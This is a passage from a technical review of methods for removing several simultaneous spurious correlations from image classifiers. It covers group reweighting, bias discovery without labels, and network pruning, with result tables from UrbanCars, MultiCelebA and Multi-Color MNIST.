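UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, so weighting leaves the equivalent of about 290 images and subsampling leaves about 80. After weighting, about 20 images carry a quarter of the total weight. The ratio of 361 is 90.25% divided by 0.25%.

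This measures noise, not everything a network can learn from the data. The shared early layers may still benefit from the thousands of images with small weights. But the formula is too optimistic in another respect, because a large network can memorise 20 images. Their training loss then falls almost to zero, so multiplying it by 361 has little effect. Kim and colleagues saw this on MultiCelebA. Strong regularisation, which penalises large network weights, is the usual way to prevent memorisation, but it did not work there as it had with single biases. In Alavi's noise-free model, reweighting has no effect at all, because the widest-margin classifier depends only on which examples the training set contains, not on how heavily each one is weighted.

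### UrbanCars with labels for both biases

Li and colleagues ran four of these methods on UrbanCars with labels for background and object. The table gives accuracies in percent, calculated from their gaps.

| Method | In-distribution | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
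| Domain-independent | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

All four methods reduce all three gaps, so by that measure there is no Whac-A-Mole effect when the labels are complete. However, some of the reduction comes from lower in-distribution accuracy. GroupDRO's background gap shrinks from 15.3 to 10.9 points, although its accuracy on images where only the background conflicts falls by 1.6 points. Last-layer retraining loses more than three points of accuracy in each of the two groups with a single conflict.

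Domain-independent training comes closest to ignoring both biases. The group shares imply that the model's accuracy is also about 89% in the fully aligned group, so background and object hardly affect its accuracy. The model probably recognises the car itself about 89% of the time, and the other nine points of the original in-distribution accuracy probably came from the shortcuts.

Every method lowers ordinary accuracy, by 6.0 points for GroupDRO, 7.9 for last-layer retraining, 8.6 for domain-independent training and 26.5 for subsampling. Part of this loss comes from giving up cues that predict the label in the training distribution, and no debiasing method can avoid that part. Most of subsampling's loss comes instead from training a ResNet-50 on about 80 pictures.

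### Labels for only one of the two biases

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with labels for only one bias in both the training and validation data. This is more realistic, because someone who labels backgrounds may not have thought of the objects.

| Labels for | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Gap for labelled bias | Gap for unlabelled bias | Accuracy, only unlabelled bias conflicts | Accuracy, both conflict |
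|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 82.2 | 28.8 |
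| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | 0.5 | 31.4 | 64.3 | 40.8 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2 | −2.8 | 36.1 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | −2.5 | 60.2 | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4 | 8.6 | 19.1 | 78.3 | 32.5 |

All eight debiasing runs shrink the gap for the labelled bias but widen the gap for the unlabelled one. With background labels, GroupDRO widens the object gap to 26.9 points, from 11.3 under standard training. With object labels, subsampling widens the background gap to 60.2 points, from 15.4. Accuracy on images where both biases conflict rises in all eight runs, though the smallest gain is only 1.9 points.

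The additive rule explains this pattern. Alavi states it for editing images, but it also holds for weighting if the biases are independent given the label. Balancing the background groups makes the background uninformative, while the object still agrees with the label 95% of the time. Choosing every background by coin toss would produce the same distribution. In both cases, the background no longer helps the model classify images on which only the object conflicts with the label.

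The rule also implies that a classifier that ignores the labelled bias should be equally accurate whether that bias agrees or conflicts, so the last two columns should match. They match to within about two points for domain-independent training and subsampling, but differ by 23 to 46 points for GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. GroupDRO and last-layer retraining have therefore only weakened the labelled shortcut, which is also why their unlabelled gaps grow less than subsampling's.

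Subsampling on object labels does worst, probably because it keeps only about 800 images. About 760 of them still have the usual background, and there are few images to learn the shape of a car from.

In-distribution accuracy falls by only 0.2 to 5.2 points here, but this small drop is misleading because a network that has kept one shortcut can still use it on 95% of the training distribution. A debiasing run that barely lowers in-distribution accuracy may therefore have left a strong bias in place.

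Weighting and editing no longer give the same result when the biases overlap. In the earlier example of two 95% biases that both conflict in 2% of images, each has a salience of 1.91. Balancing the background groups subtracts the background's full log-odds of 2.94, which reduces its salience to −1.03. The ideal classifier then treats a country background as evidence for an urban car, while the object's salience stays at 1.91. With a core salience of 2.20, the margin is −0.75 where only the object conflicts but 1.31 where both conflict. An auditor who checked only the group where both conflict would conclude that the object bias was harmless.

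### Weights from conflicting gradients

Kim and colleagues designed a weighting method for several labelled biases. It first groups images by which biases are aligned and which conflict, without splitting them by label. Two biases therefore give four groups, whereas GroupDRO's convention of also splitting by label gives eight on UrbanCars and MultiCelebA and 40 on Multi-Color MNIST. Each of the four groups contains images of every class. A network that relies on a shortcut does well in groups where the shortcut holds and badly in the others, so a training step towards a shortcut lowers the loss in some groups and raises it in others, and only a step towards the core feature lowers it in all of them.

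A small example shows how to find such a step. Suppose a network has one adjustable parameter for the core feature and one for a shortcut. The aligned group's loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 3), with 1 for the core and 3 for the shortcut, and the conflicting group's loss falls fastest in the direction (1, −1). Standard training on a 95:5 mixture follows the weighted average, (1, 2.8), which points mostly towards the shortcut. Weighting the groups equally gives (1, 1). The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), published by Désidéri in 2012, finds the weights that make the combined vector as short as possible. Here it gives the aligned group a quarter of the weight and the conflicting group three quarters, which produces (1, 0), a step towards the core feature alone.

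When no step can lower all the losses at once, some mixture of the group gradients equals zero. This is called a *Pareto-stationary* point, and the method steers training towards one. Each batch contains equally many images from every group. The network trains on the weighted sum of the group losses, and every tenth step (on MultiCelebA) the algorithm also adjusts the group weights so as to reduce

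weighted sum of group losses + λ × squared length of the weighted sum of group gradients

λ starts at zero and grows as long as the combined gradient is not zero, so the second term gradually outweighs the first. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

The first term moves weight towards groups with a *low* loss, the opposite of what GroupDRO does. Kim and colleagues justify this by pointing to memorisation. Once batches are balanced, the network soon memorises the 150 both-conflicting images of MultiCelebA, so that group has the lowest training loss but still the worst test accuracy. GroupDRO then reduces the group's weight because its training loss is low. When Kim and colleagues tracked the weights during training, GroupDRO's fell for the smallest groups, while their own method's rose for the both-conflicting group. Their argument depends on the rare group having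 the lowest training loss. In a dataset where the rare images were too numerous or too varied to memorise, the first term could push weight towards the aligned majority.

Their ablation suggests that the first term contributes little. On MultiCelebA, fixed equal weights reach 78.4% in the both-conflicting group, the first term alone 78.0%, MGDA alone 82.3% and the full method 82.6%. But the full method varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 against 3.2 for MGDA alone.

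The choice of groups matters more. When Kim and colleagues also split the groups by label, their method fell to 78.5% in the both-conflicting group, and its results were almost identical to those for fixed weights. The new grouping also lowered subsampling from 78.0% to 67.0% and GroupDRO from 74.6% to 71.8%. Subsampling probably fell because the both-conflicting group contains 110 faces with high cheekbones and 40 with low ones, an imbalance that splitting by label removes. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that most research has used simple, coarse subgroups, such as blond and non-blond hair, so there is little evidence on how the choice of groups affects other methods.

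### How strong plain upweighting is

The table gives Kim and colleagues' MultiCelebA results in percent, averaged over three runs. LISA blends pairs of training images that share either a label but not biases, or biases but not a label.

| Method | In-distribution | Aligned on both | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 |
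| Last-layer retraining | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| GroupDRO | 83.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Upsampling | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Subsampling | 80.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Upweighting | 83.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Multi-objective method | 84.3 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Upweighting, which divides by group size, takes the both-conflicting group from 19.0% to 78.7%, ahead of GroupDRO and every other method except the new one. Nearly all of the available improvement therefore comes from having the labels and using them in the most obvious way. The new method's lead of 3.9 points is plausible but not large compared with the noise, since the standard deviation of upweighting's three runs is 3.6. Subsampling's 78.0% is perhaps even more surprising, because it cuts each of the eight groups to the 40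 images of the smallest and so trains on only 320 of the 66,952 photographs. Its success here and failure on UrbanCars suggest that the absolute number of images in the smallest group is what counts.

The ranking of methods is different for single biases. In the same paper, GroupDRO beats upweighting in worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds (89.9% to 88.0%) and on hair colour in CelebA (88.9% to 83.3%). This fits the memorisation argument, since the rarest groups are larger there. Multi-Color MNIST fits it less well, because GroupDRO is the best method there in the group that conflicts with both biases, with 52.3% against 48.1% for the multi-objective method and 37.1% for upweighting. Kim and colleagues chose their settings on that dataset by test-set accuracy, so the absolute numbers there are all somewhat optimistic.

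On UrbanCars, they report 87.6% in the both-conflicting group for their own method, 80.8% for LISA, 80.0% for upweighting and 76.0% for upsampling. Their figures for standard training, GroupDRO, subsampling and last-layer retraining are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so they presumably copied them. Their table omits domain-independent training, whose 89.4% would have been the highest figure in it.

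The 1.8-point difference doesn't show that domain-independent training is the better method, because results for the same method can vary by more than that from one research group to another. Alavi, for example, reports 80.5% worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO on UrbanCars, at least five points above what Li and colleagues found. Domain-independent training's in-distribution accuracy is also 2.8 points lower than the multi-objective method's. The omission still matters to anyone choosing a method, because a simple technique from 2020 may do as well as one designed for the problem. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, and Kim and colleagues also left domain-independent training out of their MultiCelebA experiments.

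### When retraining the last layer is enough

Last-layer retraining has the least consistent results. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it reaches 44.5% on the UrbanCars group where both biases conflict. On MultiCelebA images where only gender conflicts, it reaches 46.7%, against 58.2% for standard training. Kim and colleagues infer that the features from standard training are inadequate when there are several biases. But in Alavi's experiments, last-layer retraining reaches 86.9% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, better than GroupDRO.

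The most likely explanation is the balanced set, which Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both took from the training data. On UrbanCars, that provides about ten images per group to fit a layer with 2,048 inputs. Alavi describes last-layer retraining as using group-labelled validation data, and the UrbanCars validation set has no spurious correlations, so a quarter of its images conflict on both biases. If this explanation is right, the frozen features were already good enough, and the earlier experiments had too little balanced data.

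The network's features can still limit accuracy when balanced data is plentiful. Alavi also retrained only the last layer on images with the biases randomised. On the bird photographs with two biases, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On the cats and dogs with four biases, where the network had learned only from the biased images, it reached 19.0%, against 71.3% from retraining the whole network. Alavi concludes that this network never represented the animal. That may be too strong, because ordinary last-layer retraining with group labels reached 43.6% on the same task. But a network that has seen only biased data is clearly a poor basis for this method.

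Even methods that update the whole network can leave a bias in its features. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the features are independent of the bias, since the final layer may just have stopped using it. This could matter if someone later reuses the features for another task.

### More biases and newer methods

With four biases, some groups may have no training images to weight. Alavi's cats-and-dogs training set had 8,000 images, and each bias matched the label in 95% of them. The expected number of images that conflict with all four biases is therefore 0.05, so the training set probably had none. GroupDRO reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 0.0% for standard training and 70.9% when Alavi randomised all four biases in the images. GroupDRO's improvement must come mostly from the partly conflicting groups, which contain evidence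 against each bias. About 18 images conflict with only a given pair of biases, and about one conflicts with only a given three.

Few of the reweighting methods from 2026 run into this problem, because most of their tests cover one bias at a time. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varied how strongly it oversampled minority groups on three single-bias datasets. Worst-group accuracy was highest at intermediate settings, and the best setting differed between datasets. Oversampling too heavily made training unstable, which would presumably happen sooner with weight ratios in the hundreds.

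*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) used four benchmarks, but only CivilComments has several attributes. This collection of online comments, labelled as toxic or not, covers eight identities that a comment may mention, which makes 16 subgroups. Kim and colleagues had already argued that CivilComments is not really a test of multiple biases. They sorted the identities into gender, race and religion, and found that most toxic and most non-toxic comments mention no identity of any given type. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), which adjusts how an already trained network combines its image features, does include UrbanCars. One of its measures averages accuracy over the minority groups, and this measure has the same weakness as unbiased accuracy.

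Other recent methods use several bias labels without reweighting. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) trains a classifier for each labelled bias alongside the main one, such as lipstick and heavy make-up when the task is to predict gender. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) debiases a network's features for gender and age on CelebA, then predicts whether annotators called a face attractive. It reports error-rate differences of 13.3% between genders, 11.5% between age groups and 12.8% across the four combinations. All three are smaller than its baseline's, but its accuracy is also lower.

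The need for labels is the main practical obstacle to these methods. According to a comparison table by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining need group labels for both training and validation, and GroupDRO adds four sensitive settings to those of standard training. With several biases, someone has to label each one on every image. Kim and colleagues suggest that existing techniques for guessing missing bias labels from a partly labelled dataset could reduce this work, but someone still has to know which biases to label.

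## Finding several biases when none is labelled

Methods that work without bias labels try to infer from a network's behaviour which training images conflict with a bias. Most rely on the order in which networks learn.

### Early mistakes in place of labels

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for their digit. Networks trained to name the digit were 50.3% accurate on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the colour stayed close to 100% accurate despite the same correlation. A correlation misled the network only if the biased feature was easier to learn than the feature needed for the task.

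When a bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned images fell almost to zero early in training, while the loss on bias-conflicting images first rose and fell only later. The images that a briefly trained network gets wrong should therefore be mostly bias-conflicting, and a list of them can replace the missing labels.

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. For the deliberately biased one, it multiplies the usual gradient from each image by *p* to the power *q*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Images that the network already finds easy then count most, which reinforces its first preference. The main network weights each image by

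biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

Suppose the main network gives the right label a probability of 70% on each of two images. The biased network gives it 99% on the first image, which aligns with the bias, and 5% on the second, which conflicts with it. The images then get weights of 0.03 and 0.89. On coloured digits with 99.5% of images aligned, the method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. GroupDRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

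*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a simpler method. It trains one network in the standard way, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), or EIIL, also starts from a reference network. It divides the training data into "environments" so that the same features of the reference network go with different labels in different environments. If the reference network relies on backgrounds, one environment might contain images with the usual backgrounds and another those with unusual ones. EIIL then looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment.

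DebiAN, which Li, Hoogs and Xu introduced together with Multi-Color MNIST, alternates between training the classifier and training a second network, the discoverer, to find groups within a class that the classifier treats unequally. It has no fixed reference.

The assumption about early learning is still in use. In 2026, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and used its predictions as bias labels. On digits with a single colour bias of 99%, this raised accuracy from 88.9% to 95.8%.

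### Two biases, learned at different times

When a dataset has two biases, a network's mistakes early in training may reveal only one of them. Li and colleagues tracked a network during standard training on UrbanCars by comparing its answers, "urban" or "country", with the true type of the background, the object and the car. They used validation images in which the three are unrelated, so a 50% match with any one of them means the network isn't relying on it. After one epoch, the answers matched the background in 82.6% of images, the object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched the background and the object in roughly 71% each, and the car in 63.4%.

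The next table gives their results for the four methods. The last column is calculated from the gaps.

| Method | Epochs for reference | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Accuracy, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
| Learning from Failure | – | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 55.8 |
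| EIIL | 1 | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 50.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 42.5 |
| EIIL | 2 | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 45.9 |
| DebiAN | – | 98.0 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 29.0 |

Just Train Twice and EIIL shrink the background gap and widen the object gap when the reference network is trained for one epoch, but do the reverse when it is trained for two. The stopping point therefore determines which bias gets worse, and it is hard to choose without bias labels. Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images to decide when to stop the final training.

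A simplified case shows why this happens. If the reference model predicts from the background alone, it misclassifies the 5% of training images with an unusual background. Giving those images 19 times the weight of the others balances the backgrounds, with the same outcome as if someone had labelled only the backgrounds. A much larger factor, such as 100, would overcorrect, because images with unusual backgrounds would then carry 84% of the total weight and the background would predict the wrong label.

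The two-epoch results are harder to explain. By then the network relied on background and object about equally, so one might expect its mistakes to expose both biases to a similar degree. Li and colleagues attribute the results to the network's growing reliance on the object, but the validation figures alone don't show why the object gap shrank so much while the background gap grew.

DebiAN doesn't widen either gap, but it hardly changes anything else. It had done better on Multi-Color MNIST.

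On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, all four methods increased reliance on at least one of watermark, texture and background. Some of these increases were tiny. For Just Train Twice, the carton gain rose from 30 points to 32, a difference of one picture. EIIL lowered the carton gain to 24 points but lost almost five points of ordinary accuracy, and its background gap grew from 5.2 to 6.4 points.

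### Why some outside information is necessary

A better rule for inferring groups can't remove the need for outside information, as Alavi's limit for a single bias already implied. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that applies to coloured digits. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, and the colour agrees with it in 85%. Two different ways of generating the data would produce exactly these images.

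In the first account, the shape determines the label, apart from 25% noise. The images come from two equally large sources, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second account, the colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and the shape agrees with it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Once someone pools the sources, both accounts give the same proportions:

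| Agrees with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

If each image's source were recorded, one could see which feature's reliability changes between sources and which stays the same. Without that record, the images and labels fit both accounts equally well, however many images there are. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled dataset of the kind they consider, another account with a different set of stable features generates the same data.

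They also built both versions. The unstable feature agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant learning with known sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL does well when the shape is stable and very badly when the colour is stable, while Learning from Failure does the opposite. Neither method detects which situation applies, and each has a built-in tendency that happens to suit one of them. Only the method that was given the sources worked in both.

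Lin and colleagues suggest using information that is often recorded with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph. A weaker substitute is to infer environments from attributes unrelated to the label. Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* that this can produce useful environments if the data meet certain conditions. The proof is consistent with the impossibility result because the conditions supply what the data alone lack. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that existing methods of this type, which typically split the data into a majority and a minority, are not enough to stop a classifier from depending on spurious correlations.

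A method is suitable only if its assumption about what a bias looks like holds for the dataset. The methods below all use either other assumptions or stronger versions of the old one, and they were tested on data with more than one bias.

### Forcing the reference network to use simple features

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, observe that networks trained on more strongly biased data have more repetitive internal features. They measure this by *effective rank*, which is high when a network's features vary in many independent directions and low when a few directions dominate. Their method lowers the reference network's effective rank by rewarding correlations between features during training. They assume that spurious attributes survive this reduction better than the core feature does.

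On digits with one colour bias of 95%, an ordinary network misclassified only 20% of the bias-conflicting training images, because it had memorised many of the rest. A network trained with the rank penalty misclassified 96% of them, and almost 99% of all the images it misclassified were bias-conflicting.

On Multi-Color MNIST, a good reference network should fail whenever either colour conflicts. When only the right colour conflicts, the biased network in Learning from Failure is still 98.8% accurate, so its errors reveal almost nothing about the weaker bias. The low-rank network is 41.6% accurate on the same images.

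Park and colleagues then trained a new classifier, giving the images that the low-rank network had misclassified 50 times the usual weight. Accuracy was 97.0% where only the right colour conflicted, 79.1% where only the left did and 18.3% where both did. The average over the four groups was 73.6%, compared with 72.0% for DebiAN and 52.0% for Learning from Failure. The method therefore avoids exchanging one bias for the other, but it still misclassifies more than 80% of the images where both colours conflict. The low-rank network might also fail to learn a bias that is as complex as the core feature, in which case its mistakes would not help identify that bias.

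### Dropping images once the network has learned them

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) also treats biases as easy to learn but doesn't rely on a single moment in training. It assumes that an image is easier to learn the more spurious cues it contains. In its example, most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night. A network first separates the two by background. Once the images with the usual backgrounds are removed, it separates them by lighting. It learns to recognise the animals themselves only after the images with the usual lighting are removed too.

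Sebra automates this. In each epoch, it removes every image for which the network's probability for the right label has passed a threshold. It gives more weight to the remaining images that the network is closest to learning, so that the network learns one easy cue before starting on the next. The order of removal ranks the images in each class from most to least spurious.

UrbanCars has bias labels, so Kappiyath and colleagues could check Sebra's ranking. The correct order starts with images aligned on both biases, followed by those that conflict only on the weaker bias, then only on the stronger, then on both. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. Sebra scored 0.85, and removing learned images without the extra weighting scored 0.79. Ranking images by when standard training learns them scored 0.12, which suggests that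 the order of learning holds little usable information unless images are removed once they are learned.

Sebra trains the final network by pulling each image's internal features towards those of later-ranked images, which are less likely to share its biases, and pushing them away from those of same-class images with the same rank. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy reached 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of GroupDRO with full labels, and in-distribution accuracy was 92.5%. On CelebA faces, with smiling as the label and gender and age as biases, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.0% to 65.3%. GroupDRO scored 37.9% there, but this is hard to reconcile with its average gap of 5.8 points in the same table, so Sebra's lead over it is doubtful.

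The ranking also found biases in ImageNet that nobody had deliberately added, including watermarks on cartons, deep sea behind sharks and trees behind jackfruit. Sebra reduced the accuracy gain that a watermark gives on cartons from 40 points to 25, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points. Choosing Sebra's settings still requires a small validation set with bias labels.

### Predicting one combined bias

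In *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) try to make the reference network as biased as possible. They train it on a random tenth of the data, keep the half of each class on which it is most confident, and train a new network on that half. They repeat the selection three times. They assume that the confident half contains hardly any conflicting images. They use the last network's answer for each image as that image's bias label.

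On UrbanCars, that label has only two values, "urban" and "country", so it can't separate the background from the object. It represents whatever mixture of cues leads the network to its answer. Zhao and Zhang combine it with the true label and give rare combinations more weight.

The table compares the result with standard training, GroupDRO, and two other recent methods that use no bias labels in training, DDB and DaC. DDB generates extra bias-aligned images to train its biased network, and DaC uses heatmaps to locate the parts of an image that matter for the prediction. All figures come from Zhao and Zhang's paper and have been converted from gaps to accuracies.

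| Method | In-distribution | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO, both biases labelled | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DaC | 98.2 | 94.4 | 88.4 | 39.6 |
| DDB | 86.4 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Fine-grained balancing | 93.0 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 88.1 |

Fine-grained balancing reaches 88.1% accuracy where both biases conflict, almost 13 points above GroupDRO. This may be partly because it gives conflicting images more weight than balancing requires. If the predicted bias matches the label in 95% of each of two equal classes, weighting conflicting images 19 times as heavily as aligned ones would make the predicted bias uninformative about the label. The published formula divides by the size of each combination twice, which raises the ratio to 361 and puts 95% of the total weight on conflicting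 images. Zhao and Zhang describe the stronger weighting as deliberate, because the majority images are more varied. The stronger weighting could also explain why accuracy is slightly higher where both biases conflict than where only the object does.

Zhao and Zhang chose the final model without bias labels, by its accuracy on the worse of the two classes in the validation set. But the UrbanCars validation set is balanced, so choosing by accuracy on it favours less biased models. A real project without bias labels would rarely have such a set. Zhao and Zhang also warn that the method may fail where the network's early errors don't follow the bias, as in the usual hair-colour task on CelebA, which has only one minority group.

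### Naming biases in words

None of these methods names what it finds. Text descriptions can provide names, which let a person judge whether a correlation is spurious. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, extract the noun phrases from image captions and cluster those with similar meanings, such as "beaming face" and "big smile". They then calculate the correlation between each pair of clusters across all captions. A person reviews the most strongly correlated pairs and picks out the spurious ones, such as cats and couches, leaving those that naturally belong together, such as teeth and smiles.

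In MS-COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, this approach found several biases for the same label, such as cats appearing with couches and with keyboards. Reweighting the images to remove the link between cats and couches raised worst-group accuracy for cats from 84.9% to 90.6%, while doing the same for keyboards raised it only from 94.8% to 95.3%. Each run removed only one link, so the results don't show whether removing the link with couches increases the errors caused by keyboards.

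Captions are also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 features and found a correlation of only 0.545 between a feature's presence in the captions and in the dataset's own labels. The links between features were more reliable, at 0.781. The method can't find a bias that captions leave out, and it tests only pairs of features. A strong correlation in the captions doesn't prove that a network uses it.

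*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses an image-tagging program with a vocabulary of more than 4,000 tags to describe each picture, and a language model, instead of a person, to decide which tags are irrelevant to the class. For one UrbanCars image, the tags included "forest", "hydrant", "road" and "silver". During training, a small extra layer computes a score for each class from the irrelevant tags, and MAVias adds these scores to the main network's. If the irrelevant tags already predict the right class, the main network learns little from that image. MAVias drops the extra layer at test time.

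This approach handles any number of biases per image without dividing the data into groups. However, one of the paper's two evaluation schemes forms its test groups from the tags MAVias itself detected, so a bias the tagger missed would not lower the score. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports a cleaner test of bias discovery, in which the method correctly named both biases planted in a version of CelebA, gender and age.

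### Running the search again

A single round of discovery describes the network only as it was before debiasing. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the original network almost ignored the stripes but relied on them once the other three biases were gone. The most informative check is therefore to remove the bias found in the first round, retrain, and search the new network the same way.

Alavi proves that, in the additive model, repeated rounds of search find biases in order of salience if each round picks the edit that changes the network's output most. The search should stop only when no edit has more effect than edits known to be irrelevant. Checking only for changed answers can miss biases. If the core feature has a salience of 4 and two biases have 3 each, changing either bias on a fully aligned image lowers the margin from 10 to 4 and leaves the answer correct. Changing both lowers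 the margin to −2 and makes the answer wrong.

Zhao and Zhang's repeated selection amplifies the predicted bias instead of removing it, so it is not a second round in this sense. Sebra is closer to a second round because it discards the images that fit the first bias before looking for the next.

If the second round finds nothing, the search may have become too weak. On Multi-Color MNIST, DebiAN's discoverer detected both colours early in training, but its accuracy drifted towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the classifier improved, even though the finished classifier was only 16.0% accurate on images where both colours conflicted. One way to test the search is to add a weak artificial bias to the training images before the second round and see whether the method finds it.

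## Pruning a biased network and finetuning what is left

Most of the remedies so far train a new network, or at least a new final layer. Pruning keeps the biased network and switches parts of it off. Engineers normally prune networks to make them smaller and faster. Pruning works as a remedy for bias only if the biased network contains a *subnetwork*, a subset of its neurons and connections, that relies on the core feature more than the whole network does.

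Suppose a network recognises digits on two-coloured backgrounds by adding the outputs of three neurons, A, B and C. Each neuron contributes 1 for the shape of the digit. B also contributes 3 for the left colour, and C contributes 3 for the right colour. A colour that conflicts with the digit subtracts 3 instead. The table gives the margins, which must be above zero for a correct answer.

| Neurons kept | Both aligned | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict |
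|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 9 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| A and C | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off B removes the left-colour bias but makes the network fail wherever the right colour conflicts, which is the Whac-A-Mole effect again. Switching off B and C leaves an unbiased subnetwork, but it has only a third of the original evidence about shape, so it could easily misclassify an unusually written digit. Pruning can't keep the useful part of B and discard the rest, but *finetuning* (continuing to train the weights that remain) could, by reducing B's response to the left colour.

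### Why ordinary pruning keeps the shortcuts

A method that prunes for accuracy on biased data has little reason to remove a bias. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, show this for a linear classifier with one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and many independent biases, each of which agrees with probability *p*. The classifier's weights are frozen, and α*ᵢ* is the weight on bias *i* divided by the weight on the core feature. Pruning keeps the core feature with probability π and bias *i* with probability π*ᵢ*. The training error is then at most

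2 exp(−2*S*² / (4Σα*ᵢ*² + 1)), where *S* = π + (2*p* − 1) Σα*ᵢ*π*ᵢ*

On test data where the biases are unrelated to the label, *p* is 0.5, so the second part of *S* disappears. Keeping a bias therefore lowers the upper limit on training error but does not lower the one on test error. Because these are only upper limits, they explain why pruning might go wrong but don't prove that it must.

The remedy is to add bias-conflicting examples. If they make up a share φ of the data, the factor 2*p* − 1 becomes 2*p*(1 − φ) − 1, which is zero when φ = 1 − 1/(2*p*). For a 95% bias, φ has to be about 47%. The formula assumes that the added examples conflict with every bias. If they conflict only with the left colour, the right colour keeps its full factor of 0.9, and pruning still favours keeping it.

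Park and colleagues use the mistakes of a deliberately biased network to find conflicting examples, much as Learning from Failure does. They then learn a probability of keeping each weight, with a penalty for keeping many. Conflicting examples count more heavily in the loss, which also draws together the features of aligned and conflicting images in the same class. With 99.5% of images aligned, they report 93.4% accuracy on coloured digits, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object usually appears with its own image defect, such as fog, they report 35.9% against 27.9%. Each of these datasets has a single planted bias. When there are two biases, the mistakes of one biased network may expose only one of them, as happened on UrbanCars.

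### How BISE decides what to switch off

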